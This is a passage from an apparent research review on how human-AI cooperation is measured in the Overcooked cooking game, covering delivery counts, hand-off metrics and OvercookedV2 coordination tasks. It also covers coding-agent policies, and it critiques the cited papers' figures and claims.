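The delivery count has advantages over questionnaires. The software counts every soup automatically and in the same way, and the count does not depend on how a researcher words a question or how generous a participant feels. Participants are also usually trying to maximise it. In three of the studies they earned money for each dish, so an agent that helped the team serve more soups also helped them earn more.

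Human partners often prefer the agent that scores highest. The agent with the highest score was also the most preferred in the 2021 study, in both comparisons of two-part agents, and on four of the five layouts in the first experiment on controllable agents.

People can raise the score by compensating for an agent's weaknesses, but this is not entirely a flaw in the measure. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that a good agent should make it easy for a teammate to adapt to it. If people quickly learn to work with an agent and then serve many soups, the agent is useful to them, whether or not it adapts in return. The score with human partners may be enough for someone who only wants to know which agent to pair with people.

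### Two measures of the same pair

In these studies, researchers changed the agent and measured the effect on the score and the ratings. This can show that the agent made a difference, but not whether it did so by cooperating. Replacing a slow agent with a fast one that ignores its partner could raise the delivery count, increase the person's bonus and earn a better rating without any more cooperation.

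People's ratings of a partner also depend on how the game went, so asking for opinions does not remove this problem. Someone who has just served many soups may rate the partner as more cooperative for that reason alone. In the second experiment on controllable agents, each extra dish served raised even the ratings for predictability, which has no obvious connection to the number of soups a team serves.

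Rules for excluding data can also hide solo work. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues dropped a pair of games if the person completed fewer than five tasks in either one. Five tasks is only a little over half the work of one soup. The rule sensibly removes people who were not trying, but it would also remove a game in which the agent left the person almost nothing to do.

A solo baseline would show roughly how much of the score the agent could have earned alone, but not whether the person made the remaining soups independently or the two made them by helping each other. The recorded moves do show this, through details such as who put an onion on the counter and who picked it up. *Who is Helping Whom?* counts such hand-offs between people and agents.

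## Records of who relied on whom

In a 2026 AAAI paper, Biswas and colleagues used the record of players' moves to calculate a measure they call constructive interdependence. It counts how often one player's action enables a later action by the other and the object involved ends up in a served soup. In practice, these are mostly hand-offs across a counter.

### From moves to hand-offs

The measure uses STRIPS, a 1971 notation for planning problems. STRIPS represents the kitchen as a list of facts, such as "this counter is empty" or "the soup in this pot is ready". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before a player can take it. Taking the action makes some facts true and others false. The table shows how this works when player A passes an onion to player B.

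| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puts an onion on the counter | A holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter | A holds the onion; the counter is empty |
| B picks up the onion | The onion is on the counter; B's hands are empty | B holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; B's hands are empty |

Two actions by different players form an interdependence if everything the first makes true is among the preconditions of the second:

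$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a_i^{t+k}),\qquad i\neq j.$$

Here player $j$ acts at time $t$ and player $i$ acts $k$ steps later. Biswas and colleagues call $j$ the giver and $i$ the receiver. In the example, A puts the onion on the counter, and B could not have picked it up otherwise.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. It must be goal-reaching, meaning that the object ends up as part of the goal. Handing B an onion qualifies if B puts it in a pot and someone serves the soup, but not if the onion is still on a counter when time runs out. It must also be non-looping, meaning that the giver does not get the object back later in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before. This prevents two players from raising the count by passing one onion back and forth. A dish can come back with soup in it because its state has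 changed.

### Similar scores, different amounts of passing

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained by four methods: COLE, maximum entropy training, hidden-utility self-play and Fictitious Co-Play. All four train an agent with a varied pool of partners and reward it for soups. The agents played with copies of themselves, with a human proxy and with people, on the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts. The researchers recruited 36 students, 23 of whom had never played Overcooked. Five students took part in a pilot and the other 31 in the main study.

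The table gives the results for Counter Circuit, where one player can make a soup alone. The first number in each cell is the average score in points, and the second is the average number of constructive interdependences per game.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With the human proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 / 10.23 | 100 / 7.52 | 76.21 / 1.89 |
| Maximum entropy | 100 / 1.05 | 140 / 1.05 | 50 / 0.92 |
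| Hidden-utility self-play | 120 / 1.82 | 160 / 4.50 | 41.11 / 1.38 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 60 / 0 | 100 / 6.02 | 22.55 / 0.97 |

In self-play, COLE and hidden-utility self-play each scored 120 points, or six soups, which take 18 onions and 6 dishes. The COLE agents passed about 10 of those 24 objects to each other and the other pair passed about 2, a difference the scores don't show.

In the same comparison, the COLE agents passed more than five times as many objects but served no more soups. When agents played with the human proxy, the two with the most hand-offs had the lowest scores. These results are some evidence against the idea that passing is the better way to play, although Carroll and colleagues designed Counter Circuit so that passing onions over the counter would be faster than carrying them round, and Biswas and colleagues also describe the coordinated strategy as more efficient.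 The COLE agents may have lost time in other ways, or their hand-offs may have been slow because onions waited on the counter until the partner came round for them.

Every agent averaged fewer than two hand-offs per game when playing with people. The COLE teams served about 3.8 soups, with roughly one hand-off for every two. Biswas and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.19 between reward and constructive interdependence in this layout, and conclude that agents can score well in it without meaningful cooperation.

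COLE's teams with people had the highest average score and made the most hand-offs, but the other agents rank differently on the two measures. The maximum entropy teams had the second-highest score and the fewest hand-offs. Across the four averages in the table, the correlation between score and hand-offs is 0.79, but this comes almost entirely from COLE, and four points are far too few to establish a relationship. The correlation of 0.19 shows that the score of a single game is a poor guide to how much passing it involved.

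The study also has no pairs of people for comparison. Passing onions is not an obvious strategy in this kitchen, and most participants were new to the game, so two students playing together might also have passed only one or two objects. If so, the low figures would be weak evidence about the agents.

### Offers that agents ignored

Besides completed hand-offs, Biswas and colleagues counted how often one player put an object on a counter and the agent never picked it up. They did this because a low number of completed hand-offs does not show who failed to cooperate.

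The first test paired each agent with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit. The script put onions on the central counter, and the agent had to move them to the pot and serve the soup. The COLE agent averaged 36 points and the maximum entropy agent 43.33, but they ignored 89% and 76% of the offered onions, respectively. The COLE agent's average of 1.8 soups took 5.4 onions, but the measure recorded only 0.6 constructive hand-offs, so the agent must have fetched nearly all of its onions itself.

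The other two agents ignored every onion and scored nothing. Their cooperation and their score were both poor, whereas the paper warns about good scores that hide poor cooperation. The zero score is odd, because either agent could have ignored its partner and cooked alone. They may have failed because they had never seen a counter full of onions in training. In *OvercookedV2*, agents that could cook well stopped working when a person left plates on the counters. If these two agents froze in the same way, ignoring the onions doesn't show that they chose to work alone rather than cooperate.

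The paper gives the maximum entropy agent 0.83 constructive interdependences in a table but 1.83 in the text. It describes the results as averages over 50 runs, but scores from 50 games at 20 points a soup cannot average 43.33, and 50 whole numbers cannot average 0.83. Both figures would fit six games with 13 soups and 5 hand-offs in total. The paper also gives an upper limit on the hand-offs possible with each agent, which is zero for the two agents that served nothing. The limit therefore seems to depend on how many soups the team served, and does not show how many hand-offs a well-coordinated pair could have made.

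The results with people are more informative. The table shows the percentage of people's offers that each agent did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 70% | 38% |
| Maximum entropy | 82% | 40% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 81% | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 98% | 37% |

Some of these "offers" were probably not meant as offers. A person holding an onion has to put it down before fetching a dish, and may do so without expecting anyone else to pick it up. In Forced Coordination, agents could not score without taking what people passed them, yet they still left nearly two fifths of it. That gives a rough idea of how many objects go unused for ordinary reasons. The rates of unused objects in Counter Circuit are about twice as high, and the difference is better evidence that agents ignored their partners than the raw percentages are.

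Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 0.97 constructive hand-offs per game in Counter Circuit, but the agent accepted fewer than 2% of the objects people put down. If people had been the givers in all of those hand-offs, they would have had to put down about 60 objects per game, which is implausible in games that ended with about one soup. In most of the hand-offs, then, the agent must have put the object down and the person must have picked it up. The measure counts both directions equally, so a team may have a respectable total because the person noticed and picked up what the agent left out.

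### Four hand-offs per soup

In Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone, Biswas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between reward and constructive interdependence. They conclude that reward can be a reliable proxy for cooperative behaviour when a layout requires cooperation.

The layout itself explains most of this. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so every soup comes with four hand-offs. If $N$ is the delivery count, the score is $R=20N$ and the number of constructive interdependences should be

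$$I=4N=\frac{R}{5}.$$

The results with people fit this almost exactly.

| Agent | Average score | Score divided by 5 | Measured interdependences |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.87 | 11.37 | 11.37 |
| Maximum entropy | 44.10 | 8.82 | 8.69 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 60.55 | 12.11 | 12.05 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35.34 | 7.07 | 7.06 |

In Forced Coordination, the measure is little more than the delivery count multiplied by four. The close match between the two helps check that the software finds hand-offs correctly and counts dishes as well as onions. But it can't confirm that reward reflects the quality of cooperation, because a pair that serves six soups will make 24 constructive hand-offs whether the players time them well or leave each other waiting at an empty counter. The finding that people rely on agents more in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit is likewise a result of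 the kitchen layouts.

If every game had exactly four hand-offs per soup, the correlation would be 1. The paper does not explain why it is lower. Some games must have departed from this ratio, perhaps because of objects in soups still unfinished at the end, but the differences largely cancelled out in the averages.

### Soups with too few hand-offs

Several of the simulated pairs in Forced Coordination have fewer than four constructive interdependences per soup.

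| Pair | Soups | Hand-offs needed | Constructive | Non-constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE with a copy of itself | 10 | 40 | 30.43 | 6.83 |
| COLE with the human proxy | 10 | 40 | 35.00 | 3.32 |
| Maximum entropy with the human proxy | 9 | 36 | 29.50 | 9.53 |
| Hidden-utility self-play with the human proxy | 9 | 36 | 30.00 | 7.67 |

The agents cannot have served soup with fewer objects, so the explanation must be how the researchers counted or averaged.

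The non-looping condition could account for part of the gap. Suppose the left-hand player passes an onion, the right-hand player puts it back because the pots are full, and the left-hand player takes it and later passes it again, after which it goes into a soup. The first pass does not count as constructive because the giver got the onion back, and the last does not count because the receiver had already held it. The record therefore shows three non-constructive hand-offs and no constructive one, although one was necessary. At that rate, the non-constructive hand-offs in the table could account for at most about half of the shortfall for maximum entropy and hidden-utility self-play, and about a quarter for COLE.

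The rest is more likely due to a mismatch between the two kinds of average. All the simulated scores with copies and with the proxy are exact multiples of 20, which would be very unlikely for averages over games that varied. The interdependence figures are mostly fractions. The scores may be rounded, or they may describe typical or best games while the interdependences are averages over all of them. The two sets of figures cannot describe exactly the same games, because COLE's constructive and non-constructive hand-offs together total only about 37 and 38, and ten soups need 40.

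The figures for the maximum entropy agent may also include a copying error. Its constructive interdependences are exactly the same with a copy of itself as with the human proxy (1.05 in Counter Circuit and 29.5 in Forced Coordination), although its scores with the two partners differ. In Forced Coordination, it served seven soups in self-play, which should take 28 hand-offs, so the 29.5 is probably the self-play figure.

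Other errors affect the paper's claims more than its data. The text lists maximum entropy as the highest scorer with the proxy in Counter Circuit, at 140 points, but hidden-utility self-play scored 160. It also reports that non-constructive interdependences always outnumber constructive ones in that layout when agents play with copies of themselves, but COLE had 10.23 constructive and 6.58 non-constructive. It describes the task as delivering three soups, although some pairs scored 200 points, or ten soups at the usual 20 points each.

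None of this changes the main result for Counter Circuit. Rounding can't explain the difference between 10.23 and 1.82 hand-offs at the same score, but someone would have to repeat the simulations before relying on the exact numbers.

### Cooperation that leaves no hand-off

Each handover adds two interactions, one to put the object down and one to pick it up. A soup made without handovers takes nine interactions, while one with four handovers takes 17. Passing is worthwhile if it saves enough walking, as it can in Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, where the onions are one step from the pot, two players who passed every onion over a counter would slow each other down, but the measure would still count each pass as constructive.

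Good cooperation can also produce no hand-offs. In Asymmetric Advantages, the efficient plan is for the right-hand player to fill the pots and the left-hand player to serve. The two share a pot but never need to pass anything over a counter. On a strict reading of the definition, this does not count as interdependence, because the cook's last onion only starts the soup cooking, and the soup becomes ready to scoop only after time passes. The software appears to follow the strict reading. Two Fictitious Co-Play agents served three soups together in Counter Circuit with no interdependence of either kind, which would be surprising if filling a pot for a partner to empty counted as one.

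In Coordination Ring, the players cooperate by walking around in the same direction, and in Cramped Room by keeping out of each other's way at the pot. A player who steps aside gives the partner nothing to pick up. The measure suits the two of the five original layouts that Biswas and colleagues chose, where players are meant to cooperate by passing things across a counter.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. The new measure covers only sequential and reciprocal interdependence, two of the four kinds that earlier researchers distinguished. In sequential work, one person's output is the next person's input, and in reciprocal work the dependence runs both ways. The measure leaves out pooled work, in which people contribute separately to a shared total, and team work, in which they act on the same thing together. Two cooks who divide the kitchen sensibly and each make their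 own soups are doing pooled work, so their count is zero.

Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, identify a related problem. A low count may mean that the team failed to cooperate or that it didn't need to. Telling these apart depends on knowing what the task required. Biswas and colleagues judged this by looking at their two kitchens.

Molinghen and colleagues use a program to determine whether a map requires cooperation in a different grid game. Agents must reach exits past laser beams that kill anyone of another colour, and an agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let a teammate through. The program translates the rules into a logical formula and checks whether the team can win within a set number of moves without anyone blocking a beam for anyone else. If it cannot, the map requires cooperation. On such maps, with agents trained by five methods,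 at most 29.4% of team members reached an exit on average, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of games. The agents earned rewards for individual exits, so their scores rose although they hardly ever gave the help that a complete success required.

The bonuses that agents receive during training have that flaw, but the delivery count in Forced Coordination does not, because an unfinished soup earns nothing. In Counter Circuit, one player can make a soup alone, but it is unclear how many hand-offs the fastest joint plan would contain. If a near-optimal planner passed ten objects per game, a team that passed one would be missing an opportunity. If the planner passed two, the low counts would be close to ideal.

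### Rewarding agents for hand-offs

Biswas and colleagues also tried using their measure as part of the training reward:

$$r_{\text{modified}}=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}},$$

where $r_{\text{teaming}}$ comes from constructive interdependences. Unlike the training bonuses in the 2019 paper, this one pays for something that takes two players.

Agents were trained for 5 million steps with and without the extra term, using maximum entropy training, hidden-utility self-play and Fictitious Co-Play. Constructive interdependence rose throughout training under all three methods when the term was included, but hardly changed without it. Task reward was about the same either way.

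The agents can evidently learn to pass objects when passing increases their reward, so the low counts elsewhere arise because ordinary training gives them little reason to try, not because they are unable to. Biswas and colleagues connect this with a known difficulty in which agents settle on safe solo strategies. A joint strategy fails whenever the partner does not cooperate, so agents rarely explore it long enough to see it succeed.

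They present the experiment as preliminary and as a way to teach agents to cooperate without losing points. The unchanged task reward can also count against them, because deliveries should have gone up if more passing had made the teams more efficient. The new hand-offs may simply have replaced walking that took equally long. Their value might instead be in preparing an agent for a person who wants to pass things, but training curves cannot show that. Testing it would require games in which new partners offered objects to both kinds of agent, and one could compare how often each kind ignored the offers. The number of hand-offs would no longer be good evidence by itself, because an agent that earns points for passing onions may pass them whether or not its partner benefits.

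### Idle time, movement and shares of the work

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, took two simpler measures from the same kind of record, how long each player was idle and how long both were active at once. Their agent had learned several strategies from recorded games between people and, during play, gave more weight to whichever best predicted its partner's recent actions. They compared it with an agent trained with a single cloned model of human play, in one-minute games with 125 participants on the five original layouts.

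With the new agent, the two players were active together for longer on every layout except Coordination Ring, and the agent itself was idle for less time on all five layouts. But teams served significantly more soups on only two, Cramped Room and Forced Coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, the players were active together for longer but didn't clearly deliver more soups. In Coordination Ring, people preferred the other agent, even though it spent more time idle.

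Activity is easy to measure in any kitchen, and a long idle period can reveal an agent that is stuck or leaving all the work to its partner. But measuring activity doesn't show whether it was useful to anyone. Two cooks who make separate soups without pausing have no idle time, and a player who waits for a partner to come through a narrow passage is idle for a good reason. When a person's idle time falls, the agent may be causing fewer delays or making more work for the person.

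Another approach is to count each player's share of the work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, recorded who carried each soup to the serving point in a copy of Cramped Room. After exclusions, their data covered 23 people who each played 20 games with the same agent, whose policy was fixed. The teams' scores showed no significant trend over the 20 games, but the people made a growing share of the deliveries. In a separate group of 18 human pairs, scores rose steadily.

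The teams therefore changed how they worked even though their scores stayed flat, and since the agent's policy was fixed, the people must have caused the change. McDonald and Gonzalez think the people were still learning, but that their improvement did not show in the score because the agent could do most of the task alone. They offer the study mainly as a demonstration of their software, and the measure is crude, since serving is only one of the nine interactions a soup requires. A person who delivers more soups may be doing more of the work, or may have left the onions to the agent and taken over the dishes. The researchers favour the second explanation, which would mean that the players had changed jobs while the person's total contribution stayed much the same.

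A broader count avoids giving all the credit to the last step. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which tested a language-model agent in a burger-making version of the game, defines the agent's contribution as its share of the key events in a recipe:

$$CR^{i}=\frac{KE^{i}}{KE^{i}+KE^{h}}\times 100\%.$$

Here $KE^i$ and $KE^h$ are the numbers of key events, such as cooking the beef, that the agent and the human completed. A result near 0% or 100% means that one player did nearly everything, which can't be established from a delivery count or a low number of hand-offs. A result of 50% is harder to interpret, because the players might have prepared every burger together or each made half of them without paying attention to the other.

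An equal division of work is not always best. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) generated new kitchens automatically, searching for ones that produced different patterns of work. They first had a near-optimal joint planner control both players. In some kitchens, where both players could easily reach everything, the planner divided the work evenly or almost evenly. In others, the dispensers, pot and serving point lay along a narrow corridor, and the best plan was for the player inside it to do all the work while the other did nothing. That pair would look like a complete failure of teamwork on any measure of contribution, although a single planner was coordinating both players.

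Fontaine and colleagues then had people play in a selection of the generated kitchens with a robot that ran the same algorithm in each one. The division of work and measures of coordination, such as the share of time both players were moving, varied greatly between kitchens. Simultaneous movement and workload therefore depend on the kitchen as well as the agent. Researchers can use these measures to compare two agents in the same kitchen, but an agent that often moves at the same time as its partner in one kitchen may spend much of its time blocked in another.

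## Kitchens with hidden information or unseen layouts

Because scores depend so much on the kitchen, several groups have tried to build kitchens in which players can score high only by coordinating. Some hide information from one player so that the other has to pass it on. Others put agents in unfamiliar kitchens with new partners.

### Hiding the recipe

In the coordination tasks of *OvercookedV2*, a player sees only the five-by-five square of tiles centered on it. The kitchens have several ingredients, and each soup must match a recipe that the game draws at random. A tile called the recipe indicator displays the current recipe, but only one player can get close enough to read it. The game also randomizes the players' starting positions.

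Limiting how far agents can see makes little difference by itself. In the five original kitchens, self-play agents with a restricted view scored about as well as earlier agents that could see everything, or better. Most of those kitchens are small, and an agent can usually walk over and look. Random recipes matter more, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot produce the right dish when the recipe keeps changing.

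A player who knows the recipe can pass it on with an arbitrary signal, such as an onion on the middle counter, but only if both players know what the signal means. Some of the kitchens also have a button that displays the recipe for a few steps. *OvercookedV2* calls this grounded communication, because the game supplies the meaning and the players need no prior agreement. Each press deducts points, 5 according to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

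A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. If a pair serves $C$ correct dishes and $W$ wrong ones and presses the button $B$ times, its score is

$$R = 20C - 20W - 5B.$$

The score is therefore no longer a multiple of the delivery count. A score of 130 could come from seven correct dishes with two presses, nine correct dishes with ten presses, or eight correct dishes with one wrong dish and two presses.

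The penalty is meant to stop a cook from ignoring its partner. Without it, a cook who could reach all the equipment in a kitchen with two possible recipes could alternate between the dishes and earn points for about half of them or more. According to *OvercookedV2*, this strategy would average zero points with the penalty.

That is true if the game draws a new recipe after every delivery. But the paper describes the new draw as following a successful delivery, as does *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), which builds on the same kitchens. If a wrong dish leaves the recipe unchanged, the next dish in the alternation must be right. For each new recipe, the cook delivers the right dish first half the time and earns 20 points; otherwise it loses 20 and then earns 20. It averages 10 points from 1.5 dishes, or about 6.7 points a dish, a third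 of what a fully informed cook would earn.

In any kitchen where one cook can do all the cooking, a cook that ignores its partner could reach a moderate score of about 60 points by serving nine dishes. It could not plausibly reach 194, the highest self-play average in the tasks that require players to agree on signals, because that would take 29 dishes in 400 steps and the best pairs in the original kitchens serve about 16.

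### Three kinds of task

*OvercookedV2* has three classes of task, each with a simple layout and a more complex one.

In Grounded Coordination, one player can see the indicator and the other has to cook. The informed player can use the button, which carries a penalty, or invent a signal. Partners that train together tend to invent a signal to avoid the penalty, but a partner from outside that training will not understand it.

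Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button. The players have to settle on a code during the game, which no fixed policy can do with every partner, and their only help is feedback on whether a delivery was correct. A cook might try one dish when its partner stands on the left and, if that dish is correct, make it again the next time it sees its partner there.

Demo Cook has neither a button nor delivery feedback. The informed player starts the soup by putting the first ingredient in the pot, and the other player has to infer from this what to cook.

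### The 2025 scores

The researchers tested four training methods, including state augmentation, which starts games from positions that other agents have reached. Other-Play randomly swaps the labels of the two recipe ingredients, separately for each player, so that a private code linking a counter to an ingredient stops working. The table gives average scores, first in self-play and then in cross-play with agents trained by the same method.

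| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
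| Demo Cook Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

The self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with copies of themselves and between −81 and 40 with each other. A score of −81 in Test-Time Simple means the players served about four more wrong dishes than correct ones, which is worse than serving nothing. Recordings of the games show some agents stalling and others repeatedly serving the wrong recipe.

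The high self-play scores are better evidence of cooperation than any scores in the original kitchens, where two agents could in principle reach the maximum without looking at each other. In the kitchens with no button, the cook in a high-scoring pair can only learn the recipe from its partner's behaviour. The low cross-play scores show that this cooperation depends on a code that other agents don't share.

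State augmentation helped much less in these kitchens than in the original ones, except in Demo Cook Simple, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. Unfamiliar situations are therefore evidently not the whole problem, but in Demo Cook Simple an agent may fail to understand a demonstration partly because it has never seen the pot in the state shown.

The test of Fictitious Co-Play was weak. The training pool had eight agents instead of the original 32, and the resulting agents scored poorly even when paired with copies of themselves. *OvercookedV2* says that a method called off-belief learning should do well in the kitchens with a button, but does not test it. The paper concludes that the kitchens, especially those where agents must form a code during play, require fundamentally new methods.

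*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) presents a method that gives agents information about what their partner is attending to. The paper tests the method on Demo Cook Simple and leaves the other layouts to future work.

### Policies written as code

In November 2026 Chirra and colleagues reported high cross-play scores on all six layouts without a new learning algorithm. They used coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running programs. The model writes a policy as code, tests it and revises it. The finished policy plays without calling the language model.

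Each run began in a fresh workspace with a description of the rules and a template for the policy. The coding agent had two hours and no access to the simulator's source code, the internet or the results of any other run. It was told to write a policy that would score well with independently written partners, but it could test the policy only in self-play. The researchers worded the prompt differently for each run so that identical instructions could not cause any agreement between runs.

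They made six runs with each model and paired every policy with the other five, in both roles, for 1,024 games per pairing. The table compares the cross-play scores with the best result for any older method. The older methods include two that Chirra and colleagues added to the 2025 set. One of these, maximum entropy training, scored 83 in Grounded Coordination Ring.

| Layout | Best older method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 in self-play |
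|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 | 200 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 | 212 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 | 158 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 | 174 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 | 231 |

Claude Fable 5.1's policies lost at most 28 points when they played with policies from other runs, while Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 to 120 in Test-Time Wide. Weaker models did much worse on the two test-time layouts, where GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8 and 4.

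In Grounded Coordination Simple, the coding agents' policies scored about 140 when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 154 for ordinary self-play agents. Part of the difference is probably the penalty for pressing the button, which a pair with a private code can avoid. A pair can therefore score slightly lower in self-play because it communicates in a way that unfamiliar partners understand.

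GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, beat every older method in cross-play on all six layouts even when it wrote a policy in a single step, with no tools or testing. Its scores ranged from 119 to 186. Revising the policies using self-play tests usually raised the scores, but in Test-Time Wide the revised policies scored 177 and the single-step ones 185.

### How the programs coordinate

These policies are readable code, so one can check how they respond to a partner. One can't learn this from a delivery count, or from a neural network without further analysis.

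In Grounded Coordination Simple, one of GPT-6 Astra's policies has the informed player watch the shared pot. This player presses the button when a new batch is due or when the cook has started the wrong soup, and adjusts its timing to how fast the cook fills the pot. In Demo Cook Simple, a policy by Claude Opus 5 has the informed player put in the first ingredient and the other player fetch more of the same.

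The programs for the test-time layouts are more elaborate. In one by Claude Fable 5.1, the cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including the possibility that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each after deliveries. In another, the sender changes its signal if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the cook begins the wrong dish. GPT-6 Astra wrote a policy in which both sides adjust. The sender records what the cook does after each signal and reuses the signals that worked, while the cook treats a late change of signal as a correction.

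One of Claude Fable 5.1's policies lets the partner choose the soup. If the cook has soup ready but has never understood its partner's signals, it puts an empty plate on a shared counter. The partner, who knows the recipe, can fill the plate with the right soup and pass it back for delivery.

These extracts show that the policies contain rules for adapting, but not how often the policies use them. Two policies that happen to start with the same code may never need to adapt. Removing the adaptive rules and measuring how far the cross-play score falls would show how much those rules contribute.

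The coding agents also had to keep a log of their experiments, and one entry is close to a solo baseline. Claude Fable 5.1 tested a policy for Test-Time Simple with a partner that sent no signals. The policy averaged −3.8 points, compared with 180 when paired with a copy of itself, so almost the whole score depended on the partner. The −3.8 is low partly because the policy stops after two deliveries if it receives no signal. A cook that kept alternating dishes might have earned more.

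Grounded Coordination Ring is a less convincing test of cooperation. In one of GPT-6 Astra's policies for this layout, the cook can walk to a button and read the recipe itself. A cook that did this before every dish would earn 15 points per dish and reach 130 points with about nine dishes, without help from its partner. The paper gives no score with an idle partner for this layout, so it is hard to know how much of the 130 to 150 points came from communication.

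### Would a stranger understand?

Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play scores between runs of one method a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for zero-shot coordination. Runs that cannot work with each other are unlikely to work with unfamiliar partners, but runs may also work together because they all make the same assumptions.

Even when six runs of one language model exchange no information, they share everything the model learned in training, including which signals are natural. In one Claude Fable 5.1 program for Test-Time Simple, the sender marks the top counter for the first recipe and the lower counters for the second. GPT-6 Astra's programs for the same layout also start with a code based on position. In Test-Time Wide, a Claude Fable 5.1 sender stands on the left facing left for one recipe and on the right facing right for the other.

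Some of these signals might make sense to a person. A note in the code for Test-Time Wide mentions an ingredient supply on the left, so the sender may in effect be pointing to the ingredient it needs. Other signals may depend on how the task description numbers the recipes, which a person looking at the kitchen would have no reason to know. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may have helped, and add that people also rely on a common understanding of actions when they coordinate with strangers.

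Pairing different models is a somewhat harder test. On every layout, these mixed pairs scored above the best cross-play result of the older methods, and GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. The models come from different companies, but they have probably learned from much of the same public text and code, so the partners are still somewhat related.

But shared training does not automatically make policies agree. When the researchers told the coding agents to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote policies with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Even with the usual instructions, GPT-6 Astra's first attempts at Test-Time Wide averaged 176 in self-play and 36 in cross-play. The models can evidently write either private codes or widely compatible ones, and compatibility took some deliberate effort.

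The researchers also checked whether the models already knew the benchmark by asking them to name the six layouts, explain the coordination problem in each and draw the maps. GPT-6 Astra named none of the layouts and scored 0.10 out of 1 overall, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six and scored 0.66. None of the four models drew any map exactly. Since GPT-6 Astra's policies did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1's, memorised solutions probably don't explain the results. A model may still have absorbed useful ideas about such games without being able to recall this one by name.

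Results on two new layouts, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, are further evidence against memorisation. In cross-play, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 66 and 77, Claude Fable 5.1's scored 64 and 75, and agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 31 and 36, although the last group's self-play score on Block Grid was 90, against at most 76 for any coding agent.

Chirra and colleagues did not test these kitchens with people or with programs based on human play. They ran that kind of test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents trained with a variant of self-play averaged 24.4 out of 25 with agents from other runs, but only 4.4 with a program that follows conventions popular among human players. Policies by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.5 with each other and 14.9 with that program. When they gave the model a written description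 of the conventions, its policies scored 20.3 with the program.

The Hanabi results show that agreement between runs can reveal little about how a policy will do with an outside partner. They also suggest that the coding agents' policies would lose some of their score with an unrelated partner, but less than the trained agents would. In *OvercookedV2*, the loss would probably be smallest where the button carries the message and larger where both players have to guess a code. The log for Test-Time Simple supports the expectation of a larger loss when players have to guess. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several imitation partners to test its policy, and the policy remained incompatible with one that signalled by the number of objects on the counters.

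### When the kitchen is new as well

An agent trained in one kitchen may learn to play only in that kitchen. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2025), Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues therefore train agents on computer-generated layouts and test them on the five original ones, which the agents have never seen. The rules are the same as in the original game, and agents still see the whole kitchen.

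The researchers compared four ways of choosing the training layouts. The simplest places walls, pots, dispensers and serving points at random. The second replays the random layouts that the agent seems likely to learn most from, and the third also edits them. The fourth, called PAIRED, trains a second network to design layouts suited to the agent's current ability. None of them guarantees that a soup can be made in every layout.

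After nearly 400 million steps of training, the best agents, which were trained with PAIRED, averaged 9.5 points on the five test layouts, less than half a soup per game. Agents of the same design trained on those layouts averaged 217. Ruhdorfer and colleagues count a layout as solved if a pair delivers more than one soup. The PAIRED agents solved 14.6%, and most of the others solved none. The successes were mainly in Asymmetric Advantages and Cramped Room, where one player can do everything.

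These scores come from games between copies of the same agent, so they reflect the new kitchen alone. With a new partner as well, the total loss has two parts:

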